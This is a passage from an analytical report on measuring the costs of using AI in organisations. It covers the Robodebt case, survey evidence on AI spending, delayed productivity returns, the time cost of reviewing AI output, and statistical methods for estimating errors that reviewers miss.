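Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, claimed back welfare payments from people whose income appeared higher than they had reported. It applied a fixed rule and involved no machine learning, but it is relevant to AI because its designers counted the savings from automation without counting the errors.

The May 2015 budget projected that a package of welfare compliance measures, including this one, would save A$1.7 billion over five years. Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year between people's tax records and the income they had reported to the welfare agency. At its height, the automated system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

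The system mishandled annual income. Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period. If people didn't supply payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier, the system divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while claiming.

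| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the system assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate that the government had overpaid her by A$450 each fortnight and bill her A$5,850, although she owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

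In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averaged income in this way didn't fit the law, and that the proposal that went to cabinet was misleading. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

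The government counted each debt it raised as money it would recover. It left out the false debts, the hours people spent looking for old payslips, the distress, and the cost of paying the money back. In 2020 it agreed to refund about A$721 million, and a court settlement the following year added A$112 million in compensation. According to the commission, the government had spent about A$971 million on the scheme and saved about A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, which takes the loss past A$1 billion. The courts thus made the government bear part of the cost, but only after years in which the scheme had appeared to save money.

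Officials had several chances to stop the scheme earlier. One was the 2014 legal advice. Others came from March 2017, when members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal against these rulings. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped hardly anyone except the person who had brought the case.

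The public found out mainly because so many people received wrong letters at about the same time. Around Christmas 2016, recipients began comparing their letters through the online campaign #NotMyDebt, and journalists took up the story. The government did not concede that averaging was unlawful until November 2019, in a case legal aid lawyers had brought for one of the people it had pursued.

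## Does the money go to the uses that are easiest to count?

Finding out how organisations usually choose what to do with AI takes data on many organisations, not just disputed cases like Robodebt. There is some evidence on whether countable gains attract adoption, but it is mixed. There is hardly any on whether the uses organisations choose for this reason cause more hidden harm than the ones they pass over.

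### A hypothetical $100

The best-known evidence that companies direct money to uses with countable gains comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Project NANDA. For *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) interviewed people from 52 organisations in the first half of 2025, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Most companies did not formally track their spending on generative AI, so the researchers asked executives to divide a hypothetical $100 between departments.

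Sales and marketing got the largest share of the money, about 70% by one figure in the report and about 50% by another. Challapally and colleagues thought back-office work often gave a better return, and put the imbalance down to "easier metric attribution". It is easier to show a board how many product demonstrations a sales team booked than how many regulatory breaches a legal team prevented.

An imaginary budget shows what executives think matters, which may differ from what their companies spend. The total also depends heavily on who answered, since manufacturers and healthcare providers typically gave sales and marketing very little. The researchers didn't rate departments for how easy their gains were to count, so the explanation rests on what people told them in interviews. Those interviews also support another explanation, since buyers said they relied on recommendations from people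 they knew, and Challapally and colleagues concluded that referrals predicted purchases better than a product's features.

Their own results also undercut the explanation. The organisations that did best with AI saved money by cutting outsourcing and outside agencies, mostly in the back office. The savings from a cancelled outsourcing contract are about as easy to count as any gain, like the consultants' bills that Domino's stopped paying. If companies simply followed countable gains, they should have used AI for this work early. Perhaps they didn't because a demonstration gets booked within weeks, while an outsourcing contract can have years left to run. In that case executives prefer quick results, which isn't quite the same as preferring countable ones.

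### Where the money has gone since

Newer figures are very different. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, combined a survey of about 500 American decision-makers with a model of the market. They estimate that companies spent $7.3 billion in 2025 on AI built for particular departments, with 55% going to coding and 9% to marketing. The other categories they list leave at most 5% for sales, so sales and marketing together received 14% or less.

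These researchers work for Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, which earns much of its money from coding tools. Their estimate also leaves out the $8.4 billion that companies spent on general tools such as ChatGPT Enterprise, which marketing staff use too. But marketing would have to account for a very large part of that spending to bring its total share near 50%.

Coding fits the claim about countable gains fairly well, because software teams already record every change they merge. The most direct support for the claim in the spending data comes from Tully and colleagues, who report that companies often list ten or more possible uses of AI and then concentrate on those that promise near-term productivity gains or cost savings. But spending on AI coding tools rose from $550 million to $4 billion in a single year, though code was no easier to count at the end of that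 year than at the start. Tully and colleagues credit the rise to models that could work through a whole codebase and carry out multi-step tasks.

Spending on general AI tools fits badly with the claim that money goes to the uses that are easiest to count. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations by task, six months after each had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. Staff used it for writing, communication, gathering information and many smaller purposes, and no single workflow dominated. Chatterji and two of his co-authors work for OpenAI, which sells the product, and the other two were its paid contractors, though it is hard to see why that would bias this finding. Gains scattered across so many tasks are hard to trace to a budget line, yet companies spent more on general tools than on all departmental tools combined.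 Few companies require office software to prove its return, and Michael Chui, a co-author of the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, comments that companies increasingly treat chatbots much like office software, as a necessary cost of doing business.

Official American data measure how many companies use AI, not how much they spend on it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those asked. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. The table compares the survey results and the coding figure from Tully and colleagues with rough judgements of how easy each use is to count and check.

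| Use | Gains easy to count? | Output easy to check? | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Yes | Partly, by running it | 55% of departmental AI spending |
| Sales and marketing | Yes | Partly | 52% of firms that use AI |
| Strategy and business development | Mostly not | No | 45% of firms that use AI |
| Production, distribution and sourcing | Yes | Often | The least common uses |

If countable gains alone decided where firms used AI, production and sourcing would rank near the top, because firms have always counted units, deliveries and prices, and strategy would rank near the bottom. Strategy ranks higher than that, and the obvious reason is that today's most popular AI tools read and write text, which helps more with a strategy paper than with a loading dock. Business development can also include finding new customers, which is easier to count than strategy.

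Other surveys also give mixed results. In the McKinsey survey, 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chains reported that it had cut costs there. The equivalent figure for knowledge management (organising what a company knows so that staff can find it) was 25%. Yet knowledge management, unlike supply chains, was among the three functions where companies most often used AI agents at scale. The supply-chain savings may come from older kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts demand. Korst and Puntoni found that purchasing and IT staff used generative AI the most, while marketing and sales staff trailed. This is the reverse of the NANDA budget, although staff can use a cheap chatbot often at little cost.

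The trade site TechInformed describes a survey by the research firm Gartner in which executives named the uses of AI in IT they were pursuing. Detecting cyberattacks and automating the IT help desk tied at 54%. How easy the benefits were to count doesn't seem to have made much difference in this survey, since a help desk can count closed tickets, while the main benefit of detecting attacks is damage that never happens, which is harder to count.

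Companies probably do favour uses with quick, visible gains, but this preference looks modest compared with the effect of what AI is good at.

### Other reasons to adopt AI

Some companies buy AI for fear of being left behind. Korst and Puntoni suggest that this fear may have driven much of the early spending, before most firms measured returns. The fear has not gone away. In the McKinsey survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to increase its AI investment in the coming year, though the share crediting AI with any effect on profits had barely changed since the year before. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports that large firms are raising their AI spending even though they expect it to take five or six years to pay off, so they are unlikely to be insisting on quick proof. Much adoption also starts without a budget decision. Tully and colleagues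 estimate that 27% of spending on AI applications begins with individual users, compared with 7% for ordinary software.

Companies may also adopt AI with hardly any evaluation. Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026), in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, held workshops in mid-2025 with 15 user-experience designers and interviewed 14 of them afterwards. The designers wanted AI to make them more efficient, and their managers stressed productivity and cost savings, but the designers struggled to tell whether it worked. Several used a mixture of tools and couldn't separate the effect of any one. One relied on colleagues' impressions because a formal test was impractical. When teams did count something, they often counted sign-ups or downloads, and one designer said the measure was "just the presence or absence of experimentation at this point".

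These workplaces pushed for efficiency but had no return to show, so countable gains can't have decided which tools they adopted. The designers also described repeated prompting, checking and correcting that formal assessments left out. This is a clear case of oversight work going uncounted, although nobody timed it. The study can't show how common any of this is, because it had only fifteen participants, recruited largely through professional networks.

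The most important rival explanation is that firms adopt AI where its output is easy to check, because this predicts the opposite about harm. If firms prefer uses where mistakes show up quickly, as Catalini and colleagues think early adopters did, the popular uses would be comparatively safe. Chatterji and colleagues cite research finding that workers differ in how hard it is for them to verify AI output, which helps explain why they don't use AI for everything it can do. Coding is both easy to count and fairly easy to check, so its popularity supports either explanation. Medical scribes are a better test, because extra billing is easy to count but only the doctor who was in the room can readily check the note. Tully and colleagues estimate that spending on scribes grew 2.4 times in 2025, to $600 million. That growth fits the explanation that firms favor countable gains, but doctors also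 wanted scribes because they were exhausted.

### Do countable uses hide more harm?

None of these studies tests whether easily counted uses cause more hidden harm than others. They record where companies use AI, what they spend and sometimes what they gain. To test the claim, someone would have to look for undiscovered mistakes in both kinds of use and compare the results.

There is good evidence of hidden harms in some easily counted uses, such as the extra load on code reviewers and the errors in scribes' notes. But the uses that companies passed over might have been worse. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *CEOs to double down on AI spending in 2026* reports that chief executives and investors saw the most success with AI in marketing and customer service, and the most difficulty in security, legal work and human resources, which it describes as the applications with the greatest potential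 risk. If that is right, the popular uses may be the safer ones, since a bad advertising slogan does less damage than a bad dismissal letter. However, this is only a survey of opinion, and a use with little risk per mistake can still do a lot of harm if a company repeats it a million times.

More studies like these wouldn't settle the question, because researchers also tend to study the uses that leave records. They can study AI-written code because companies log every change, bug and reversal. Hardly anyone logs the advice an AI gives a board, so few researchers can study its mistakes. Published research will therefore tend to find harm in uses that leave records, whether or not those uses are more harmful. A count of the known problems would seem to support the claim even if it is false.

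### The gains that arrive late

Demanding proof of a return can also lead an organisation to reject good uses of AI. In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described one way this happens, which they call the productivity J-curve. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, delivers its full benefit only after firms have reorganised their work and trained their staff. That takes time and money, but the results, such as a better process, don't appear in the accounts as assets. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, roughly in the shape of a J. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* applies this work to AI-assisted programming.

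Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who do $10 million worth of work a year. It buys an AI system for $100,000 a year, and for the first year it takes ten people off their normal jobs to redesign the work around the system. Output falls to $9 million that year, then rises to $11.5 million a year for the next two years.

| Period the insurer looks at | Gain | Cost | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
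| Year 1 only | $0 | $1.1 million | −100% |
| All three years | $3.0 million | $1.3 million | 131% |
| Year 3 only | $1.5 million | $0.1 million | 1,400% |

An insurer that judges the project after a year will cancel it, and one that starts counting in the third year will credit the software with a gain that ten people spent a year preparing, though both have accurate figures. In a yearly budget round, the project would also lose to a simple writing assistant that returned 20% immediately and never improved.

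Investors may make this worse. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network, 84% of chief executives of large companies expected a new AI project to take more than six months to pay off, while 53% of investors expected a return within six months. In the example, six months is near the bottom of the dip.

Some benefits never show up in a company's accounts. A procurement executive at a large pharmaceutical company asked Challapally and colleagues how to justify a tool that would get scientists their equipment sooner, when the benefit was "several degrees removed from bottom-line impact". If the equipment speeds up a successful drug by a week, the tool could be worth far more than any marketing project. It could also be worth nothing, and the executive had no way to show which. Challapally and colleagues themselves mistake having no measurable effect on profits for having no return in their well-known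 claim that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI.

Wharton and GBK Collective found that strong returns were nearly three times as common among companies that measured growth as among those that measured only efficiency. Companies that measure only savings may be missing their best results, or companies may be more likely to measure sales when their sales have risen.

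The J-curve is also a convenient excuse. In its first year, a project that will never work looks like one whose gains are still to come, so a supplier can always ask for another year. The theory is useful to a budget holder only if the people proposing a project say beforehand what should improve and by when.

### Does the J-curve show up in company accounts?

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites 2025 Census Bureau data in which most manufacturers that adopted AI early went through disruption and then improved. The data cover AI in factories, and the evidence on newer tools is weaker.

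Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used an AI model to score companies' AI use from 1 (none) to 5 (deeply built into the business), based on their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. They compared each firm with itself over time. Outside the technology sector, profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when a firm was piloting AI than when it wasn't using it, and 12.6 points higher when AI was deeply integrated. This looks like a J-curve, but the dip was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for sector-wide changes. Only 19 non-technology firms reached the top score. Revenue per employee, the study's measure of productivity, was not significantly linked to AI use.

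The scoring method may partly explain why the top group was profitable. To score 5, a firm's report had to present AI as central to its strategy and financial performance, and a firm that used AI just as deeply but had a bad year would have been less likely to write that. Yu and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and that profitable firms can better afford AI.

*The Innovation Tax* (2026) reports a J-curve among American banks, dating adoption from the first time a bank mentioned generative AI in its filings. Banks' return on assets was about 0.1 percentage points lower than expected in the quarter before adoption and 0.3 points higher in the quarter of adoption. Banks typically earn around 1% on their assets in a year, so this is a very large jump from a technology that a bank has only just mentioned. The dip also came before adoption, whereas the theory mainly predicts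 one afterwards. More likely, banks started talking about AI when their business was picking up.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions performed better commercially, but AI may have improved their performance, or better performance may have led them to use more AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity. Together, these findings leave the J-curve plausible but unproven for generative AI. It would be unwise to reject a project because it has no return after a year, or to assume that the return will come later.

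### A direct test

A good test would start from every proposed AI project, including those the organisation rejected, because most of the data above cover only approved projects. A finance ministry would be well placed to run it, since it sees competing bids from every department. It would also have to ask staff about tools they had adopted on their own, which the bids would not include.

Before anyone decided on funding, people with no stake in the projects would score each one on how much of its gain existing records would capture within a year, its likely value, how well AI can do the task and how easy the output is to check. Scoring in advance is important because asking companies afterwards why they chose a project would be a poor substitute. TechInformed reports a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study in which the reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what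 later happened in their industries.

If countable gains attract money, projects that score high for countability should win funding more often than others of similar value, difficulty and ease of checking. To test whether the demand for proof is the cause, the ministry could introduce it in randomly chosen departments a year before the rest and see whether those departments changed which projects they funded.

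Comparing hidden harms is harder, because a rejected project never makes any mistakes. A hard-to-count project that won funding anyway is probably unusual, since it had to impress people without figures. The ministry could avoid this problem by choosing among borderline projects by lottery, then checking the funded ones for errors over several years, including harm to people outside the government. The checkers shouldn't know how each project scored.

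Suppose the ministry receives 200 proposals and funds 90 of them.

| | Easy to count | Hard to count |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Funded | 60 | 30 |
| Average hidden cost of each | $40,000 | $15,000 |

If the proposals were equally good, an even-handed ministry would have funded 45 of each kind. It has moved 15 projects from one column to the other, so:

added hidden cost = 15 × ($40,000 − $15,000) = $375,000

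The added harm is zero if no projects are moved or if hidden costs are the same for both kinds of project. The checkers would have to look for hidden benefits as carefully as for hidden costs. If each hard-to-count project also brought $30,000 more in unrecorded benefits than an easy-to-count one, the ministry would lose another $450,000 by passing over 15 of them, which is more than the added harm.

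## How can the cost of checking AI work be counted?

A lottery like the finance ministry's would take years to reveal hidden harm. The cost of oversight is much easier to count, because it is mostly hours the organisation already pays for.

### Time per task

When staff use AI for a task and check the result, the average time per task is:

time with AI = m + r + (1 − w) × h

The AI takes m minutes to produce a draft and a person takes r minutes to review it. The reviewer accepts a share w of the drafts. Somebody redoes each rejected draft by hand, which takes h minutes.

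Suppose an office writes 1,000 documents a month, each taking 30 minutes by hand. AI drafts one in 2 minutes, review takes 12 minutes, and reviewers reject 10% of the drafts. If the office counts only drafting time, AI appears to save 28 minutes a document, or 467 hours a month. But reviewing takes 200 hours and rewriting the rejected documents by hand takes 50, so the net saving is 217 hours.

| Review time per document | Hours saved per month |
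|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 333 |
| 12 minutes | 217 |
| 20 minutes | 83 |
| 25 minutes | 0 |
| 30 minutes | −83 |

The office saves no time once review takes w × h − m minutes, which is 25 here. Instant drafting by the AI would save only another 33 hours, while cutting review from 12 minutes to 8 would save 67.

An average review time can hide large differences between simple and complex work. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), which draws on reports from software engineers, found that checking takes more effort as the work gets more complex, and sometimes more than AI saves. Suppose half of the office's documents are simple, with 4 minutes of review and 2% rejected, and half are complex, with 20 minutes and 18%. The averages are the same as before, but the simple documents account for 195 of the 217 hours saved, so the office could stop using AI for the complex ones and lose only 22 hours.

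The comparison also has to include any review that human work already gets. If a colleague used to spend 5 minutes checking each handwritten document, the AI's full saving rises to 292 hours.

### How review shrinks a 90-fold speed-up

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, applied this formula to OpenAI's own models. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their work, such as reports and spreadsheets. Other experts compared the AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks used for the calculation, a professional took an average of 404 minutes to complete a task, and reviewing the AI's work took 109.

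GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, produced its work about 90 times faster than the professionals. The experts preferred its work 39% of the time. If a person reviews each result once and redoes the task whenever the AI's version is worse, the average time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the person keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the work goes 1.39 times as fast. The older GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as a person before counting review time, but using it would have slowed people down because its work won only 12.5% of the time.

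This calculation undervalues some of the AI's work because it treats every result that lost to an expert's as useless. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing work, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they called about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If people redid only that 29%, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues' figures imply a saving of about $54 a task, so one missed mistake costing $27,000 in every 500 tasks would cancel that saving.

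Today's models would win much more often than GPT-5 did. But even if a model always won, 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times. As models improve, review takes up almost all the time spent using them, and skipping it becomes the main way to save more time.

### An estimate for the whole economy

Anthropic made a similar correction in the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The company had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over the next decade. Critics pointed out that the estimate ignored unreliable output. Anthropic then multiplied the time saved on each task by the share of attempts that succeeded. The estimate fell to 1.2 points based on use of its chat service, and to 1.0 based on use by companies that build Claude into their own software.

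If some tasks limit the gains from speeding up others, as when a teacher plans lessons faster but spends just as long in class, the estimates fall to 0.8 and 0.6. Even 1.0 would return American productivity growth to its late-1990s rate.

Multiplying the time saved by the success rate is probably too small a correction for work that people check. In the office example, it reduces the saving from 467 hours to 420, nearly twice the true 217. It accounts for failures but not for the time spent reviewing drafts that turn out to be fine, and the reviewer can't know in advance which those are. Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

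The success rates are changing too. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get successful answers. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) found that much of the use had moved from short conversations to long tasks that Claude carries out by itself. These tasks may need a quite different kind of checking.

### What staff report

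Most published figures for rework come from companies that sell software. Workday (2026), which sells software for managing staff and finances, reported that nearly 40% of the time AI saves is spent fixing its output. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it surveyed 3,200 AI users at organisations with revenue of at least $100 million. Workday blames "generic tools", an explanation that favours the specialised tools it sells.

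*'AI workslop'* (Knowles, 2026) reports on a survey by Zapier, which sells office automation tools. The more than 1,100 American users surveyed spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising or redoing AI output, though 92% said AI made them more productive.

IT Brief New Zealand describes a survey of 1,400 people by another vendor, Foxit, which sells document software. Executives said AI saved them 4.6 hours a week but that they spent 4 hours 20 minutes checking its output, a net gain of 16 minutes. Ordinary users lost a net 14 minutes. These results are very sensitive to errors in people's estimates. An executive who overestimated the checking time by 10% would have gained over 40 minutes, and one who underestimated it by 10% would have gained nothing.

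The U.S. Census Bureau, which has no product to promote, used a better question in the survey reported in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). It asked people who had used AI at work that week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A careful answer already subtracts time spent checking the AI's work. A quarter said less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours. These are still guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI, and they leave out time lost by colleagues who receive bad output.

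An organisation can do better by timing a sample of its own reviews for a few weeks and recording how many drafts people reject.

### Costing the work of agents

When an AI agent carries out a long task, the bill for the AI itself can matter too. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a model for estimating the cost of software written by agents:

total cost = tokens + review + rework + infrastructure

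The cost of review is the number of checks times the hours per check times the reviewer's hourly wage. The cost of rework is the share of outputs rejected times the hours needed to fix each one times the same wage. Infrastructure costs cover the computers that run the agents.

The number of checks depends on how closely people supervise the agent. El-Ramly suggests four levels, from one check per finished feature to one per action. Safety-critical work always gets the closest supervision. Two invented examples show how the costs, excluding infrastructure, add up.

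| | Simple form field | Complex feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $0.38 | $35.48 |
| Review | $5.01 | $50.00 |
| Rework | $1.50 | $67.50 |
| Total | $6.89 | $152.98 |
| Review and rework ÷ tokens | 17 | 3.3 |

In both examples, people's time costs far more than tokens, so a firm that compared its AI bill with the old cost of writing code would miss most of the expense. The complex feature is checked only once, for an hour. If someone had to approve each of the agent's roughly 25 actions, at ten minutes each, review would cost about $208 and the total would double.

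El-Ramly hasn't tested the model on real projects, and it leaves out planning. The balance can also reverse for heavy users. In *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, Shore quotes a technology chief whose top users each spent $21,000 a month on tokens.

The last row of the table is close to what Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, calls the "Verification Tax", which is the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. A lower ratio isn't always better. Bhati warns that it can also fall because people skip tests or approve changes without reading them, and it would fall if the AI supplier raised its prices. The ratio is useful for spotting tasks that need a closer look, but it would make a bad target.

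Bhati's full list of costs includes incidents after release, but El-Ramly's does not. Neither list has a separate entry for maintaining the code in later years. In a simulation by Shore, a team that uses AI to double its output also doubles its maintenance costs. The gain disappears after five months, and the team ends up permanently slower than it would have been without AI.

### One check for several steps

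Firms can reduce the cost of review by letting AI carry out several steps in a row and checking only the last. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, worked out when this pays. For example, an AI might fetch some data, analyse it and draft a report, and a person would read only the report. If the report is wrong, the AI starts again. The expected cost is:

cost of a chain = time for one check ÷ chance that every step succeeds

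Their example has three steps. The times below are in minutes, and the time with AI covers writing the instructions and checking one attempt.

| Step | By hand | With AI, per attempt | AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken separately, the first two steps are faster by hand and only the third is faster with AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4 ÷ 0.9 = 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the end result, each 4-minute attempt succeeds 26% of the time, so the expected time is 15.6 minutes. The firm should therefore give the AI a step that it usually gets wrong, because doing that step by hand would prevent the AI from running all three steps together with a single check.

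The result depends on the assumption that the final check takes no longer when the AI does more of the work. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking time could grow with the length of the chain, and say that chaining is still worthwhile if the growth is small enough. In this example, it is worthwhile as long as a check takes less than about 9 minutes. A reviewer who has to go back through the data and analysis could easily need more than that.

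The final check also has to catch every failure. Because so many attempts fail, if even a careful reviewer missed one failure in ten, 22% of the results they accepted would be wrong, compared with about 1% for the third step on its own.

Demirer and colleagues found that the steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent, as their theory predicts. This finding doesn't show how carefully anyone checks the result.

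### When review is only a formality

Every formula above treats a recorded review as a real one. In practice, a reviewer may click "approve" after a glance. At the software company that set a target for merged changes, the share of changes with a substantive review fell sharply, which a count of approvals would not have shown. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about relying on numbers that don't show how thorough the reviews were or whether they changed any decision.

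Shallow review makes the return look higher because it takes less time and rejects fewer drafts. Suppose 100 of the office's 1,000 documents are bad. Careful reviewers spend 12 minutes on each document and catch all 100 bad ones, while hurried reviewers spend 2 minutes and catch 20.

| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Hours drafting with AI | 33 | 33 |
| Hours reviewing | 200 | 33 |
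| Hours redoing rejected documents | 50 | 10 |
| Hours saved | 217 | 423 |
| Bad documents sent out | 0 | 80 |

Counting only the hours saved would favour offices that rush their checks. Recording the hours spent checking also wouldn't show whether a reviewer had left each document open for 12 minutes while answering emails.

The ledger therefore needs some measure of how thoroughly reviewers check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests several. Managers can plant known faults and count how many the reviewers find. They can compare the typical review time with the time allowed for each decision. They can compare how often reviewers overrule the AI with how often the AI is known to be wrong. If the AI gets 10% of documents wrong and reviewers send back 2%, most bad documents are getting through.

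These measures have drawbacks. Somebody has to invent the planted faults and remove them before a document goes out. If a manager rewarded reviewers for rejecting more drafts, they would soon reject good ones. Estimating how many real errors everyone missed is harder because, unlike with the planted faults, nobody knows the total.

### Paying for review

Bhati observes that companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for people to check the output. He compares this to adding machines at the start of a factory line without adding inspectors at the end. In a study he cites of more than 100,000 software developers, AI agents raised saved code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. Review probably explains part of the gap, though developers may also have had no use for more releases.

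The obvious remedy is to increase the review budget as output grows. The office spends 12 minutes reviewing each document, which costs $8 at $40 an hour. If it doubles its output to 2,000 documents a month, it needs another 200 hours of review, or $8,000. Without that money, reviewers have to hurry, with 6 minutes per document instead of 12.

Bhati suggests tracking how much work passes every required check per hour of reviewers' time, which at least accounts for that time being limited. But the careful office gets 4.5 accepted documents per reviewer-hour and the hurried one gets 29, so this measure is also misleading unless someone checks how thorough the reviews are.

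*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes limiting review work instead. An organisation would score each submission by how much effort it takes to review and cap the total that reviewers accept in each period. People who wanted to submit more than their allowance would pay for it. This would shift the cost to whoever created the extra work and give them a reason to check their own drafts. However, people could game a score based on countable features, and a cap could delay urgent work.

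### Would counting every check block useful tools?

A reasonable objection to counting every minute of checking against AI is that organisations will reject tools worth having. Human work contains mistakes too, so a calculation that includes the time spent checking AI but leaves out the human mistakes it avoids is biased against AI. An organisation that does the calculation early may also reject a tool that people are still learning to use.

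Checking everything also limits output. Bhati argues that if a person has to read every line of code, agents can produce no more than people can read. Some organisations' agents have long produced more than that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reports that people there review at most about 0.0001% of its AI agents' activity, mostly cases that other AI systems have flagged.

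Once an organisation has counted the cost of checks, it can decide where checking is worth the money. Suppose half of the office's documents are internal notes that do little damage when they are wrong. If reviewers read all of the important documents but only one in ten of the notes, the office saves 329 hours a month instead of 217. About 45 bad notes get through. The extra 112 hours are worth $4,500, so the change pays if a bad note costs less than $100 on average.

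The counting needn't take long. Shore advises firms to measure a way of using AI, learn from the result and then stop, and never to use the figures to judge individuals. If people know their review times won't affect their pay, they have less reason to inflate them by leaving a document open while they answer emails.

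## How can undiscovered errors be counted?

The time reviewers spend checking doesn't show how many mistakes they missed. An organisation can't count undiscovered errors directly, but it can estimate their number, or at least work out a limit, and then see whether any of its measured return would remain after accounting for them.

### Checking a random sample

The simplest method is to pick finished cases at random and have an auditor examine each one thoroughly. Suppose the auditor examines 300 and finds nothing wrong. The error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors by luck. If the true rate were 1%, each case would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance of 300 clean cases in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. At higher rates it would be smaller still. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below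 1%. After n clean cases, the general rule is:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The limit rises quickly if the auditor does find errors.

| Errors found in 300 cases | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

These limits assume that the auditor spots every error in the sample. An auditor who spots only half of them can conclude from 300 clean cases that the error rate is below 2%, rather than below 1%. The result also applies only to the AI that produced the sample, so a firm that switches to a new model needs a new sample. Customer complaints are no substitute because they aren't a random sample. Kerr's insurance company, for example, heard mainly from the people it had underpaid.

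### Comparing two reviewers

If two people check the same batch separately, the overlap between the errors they find helps estimate how many they both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second reviewer caught 20 of the first reviewer's 40, so she seems to catch about half of the errors. If her 30 are half of the total, there are 60:

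estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different errors, which leaves about 10 unfound. This estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If they had found 15 errors in common, it would be 25, and if they had found 25 in common, it would be 3.

The method also assumes that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to the other's. Suppose the batch contains 100 errors, and the reviewers can't detect 40 of them because they don't have the source documents. One reviewer could still find 40 errors and the other 30, with 20 in common. They would then estimate that 10 errors remain when the true number is 50.

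Even partial blind spots can make the estimate too low. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are easy and each reviewer catches 80% of those, but only 20% of the 50 hard ones. Each reviewer finds 50 errors, and 34 appear on both lists, so together they find 66. The estimated total is about 74, so the reviewers would think that about 8 remain when there are 34.

Some errors are nearly always harder to spot than others, so it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum, especially with two AI reviewers, which often miss the same errors. The estimate is too high only when the reviewers look for different kinds of errors. If one checks the dates and the other checks the names, their lists will hardly overlap even if they find everything.

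### Planting errors

The errors that managers plant to test reviewers can also help them estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a manager adds 50 errors to a batch, and the reviewers find 40 of them, along with 36 real ones. They caught 80% of the planted errors. If they catch real errors equally often, the batch had 36 ÷ 0.8 = 45 real errors, so 9 remain.

Planted mistakes are probably easier to find than real ones, because inventing a subtle mistake takes effort. If the reviewers catch only half of the real errors, there were 72 in total and 36 remain undiscovered. A firm can reduce this problem by planting copies of real mistakes that took a long time to find.

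Planting errors can also expose a blind spot that two reviewers share, because the manager knows which errors were planted even if both reviewers miss them. If neither notices any of ten planted wrong renewal dates, the firm shouldn't trust their combined estimate for dates. But somebody has to suspect the blind spot before planting errors there.

### How many errors would cancel the gain?

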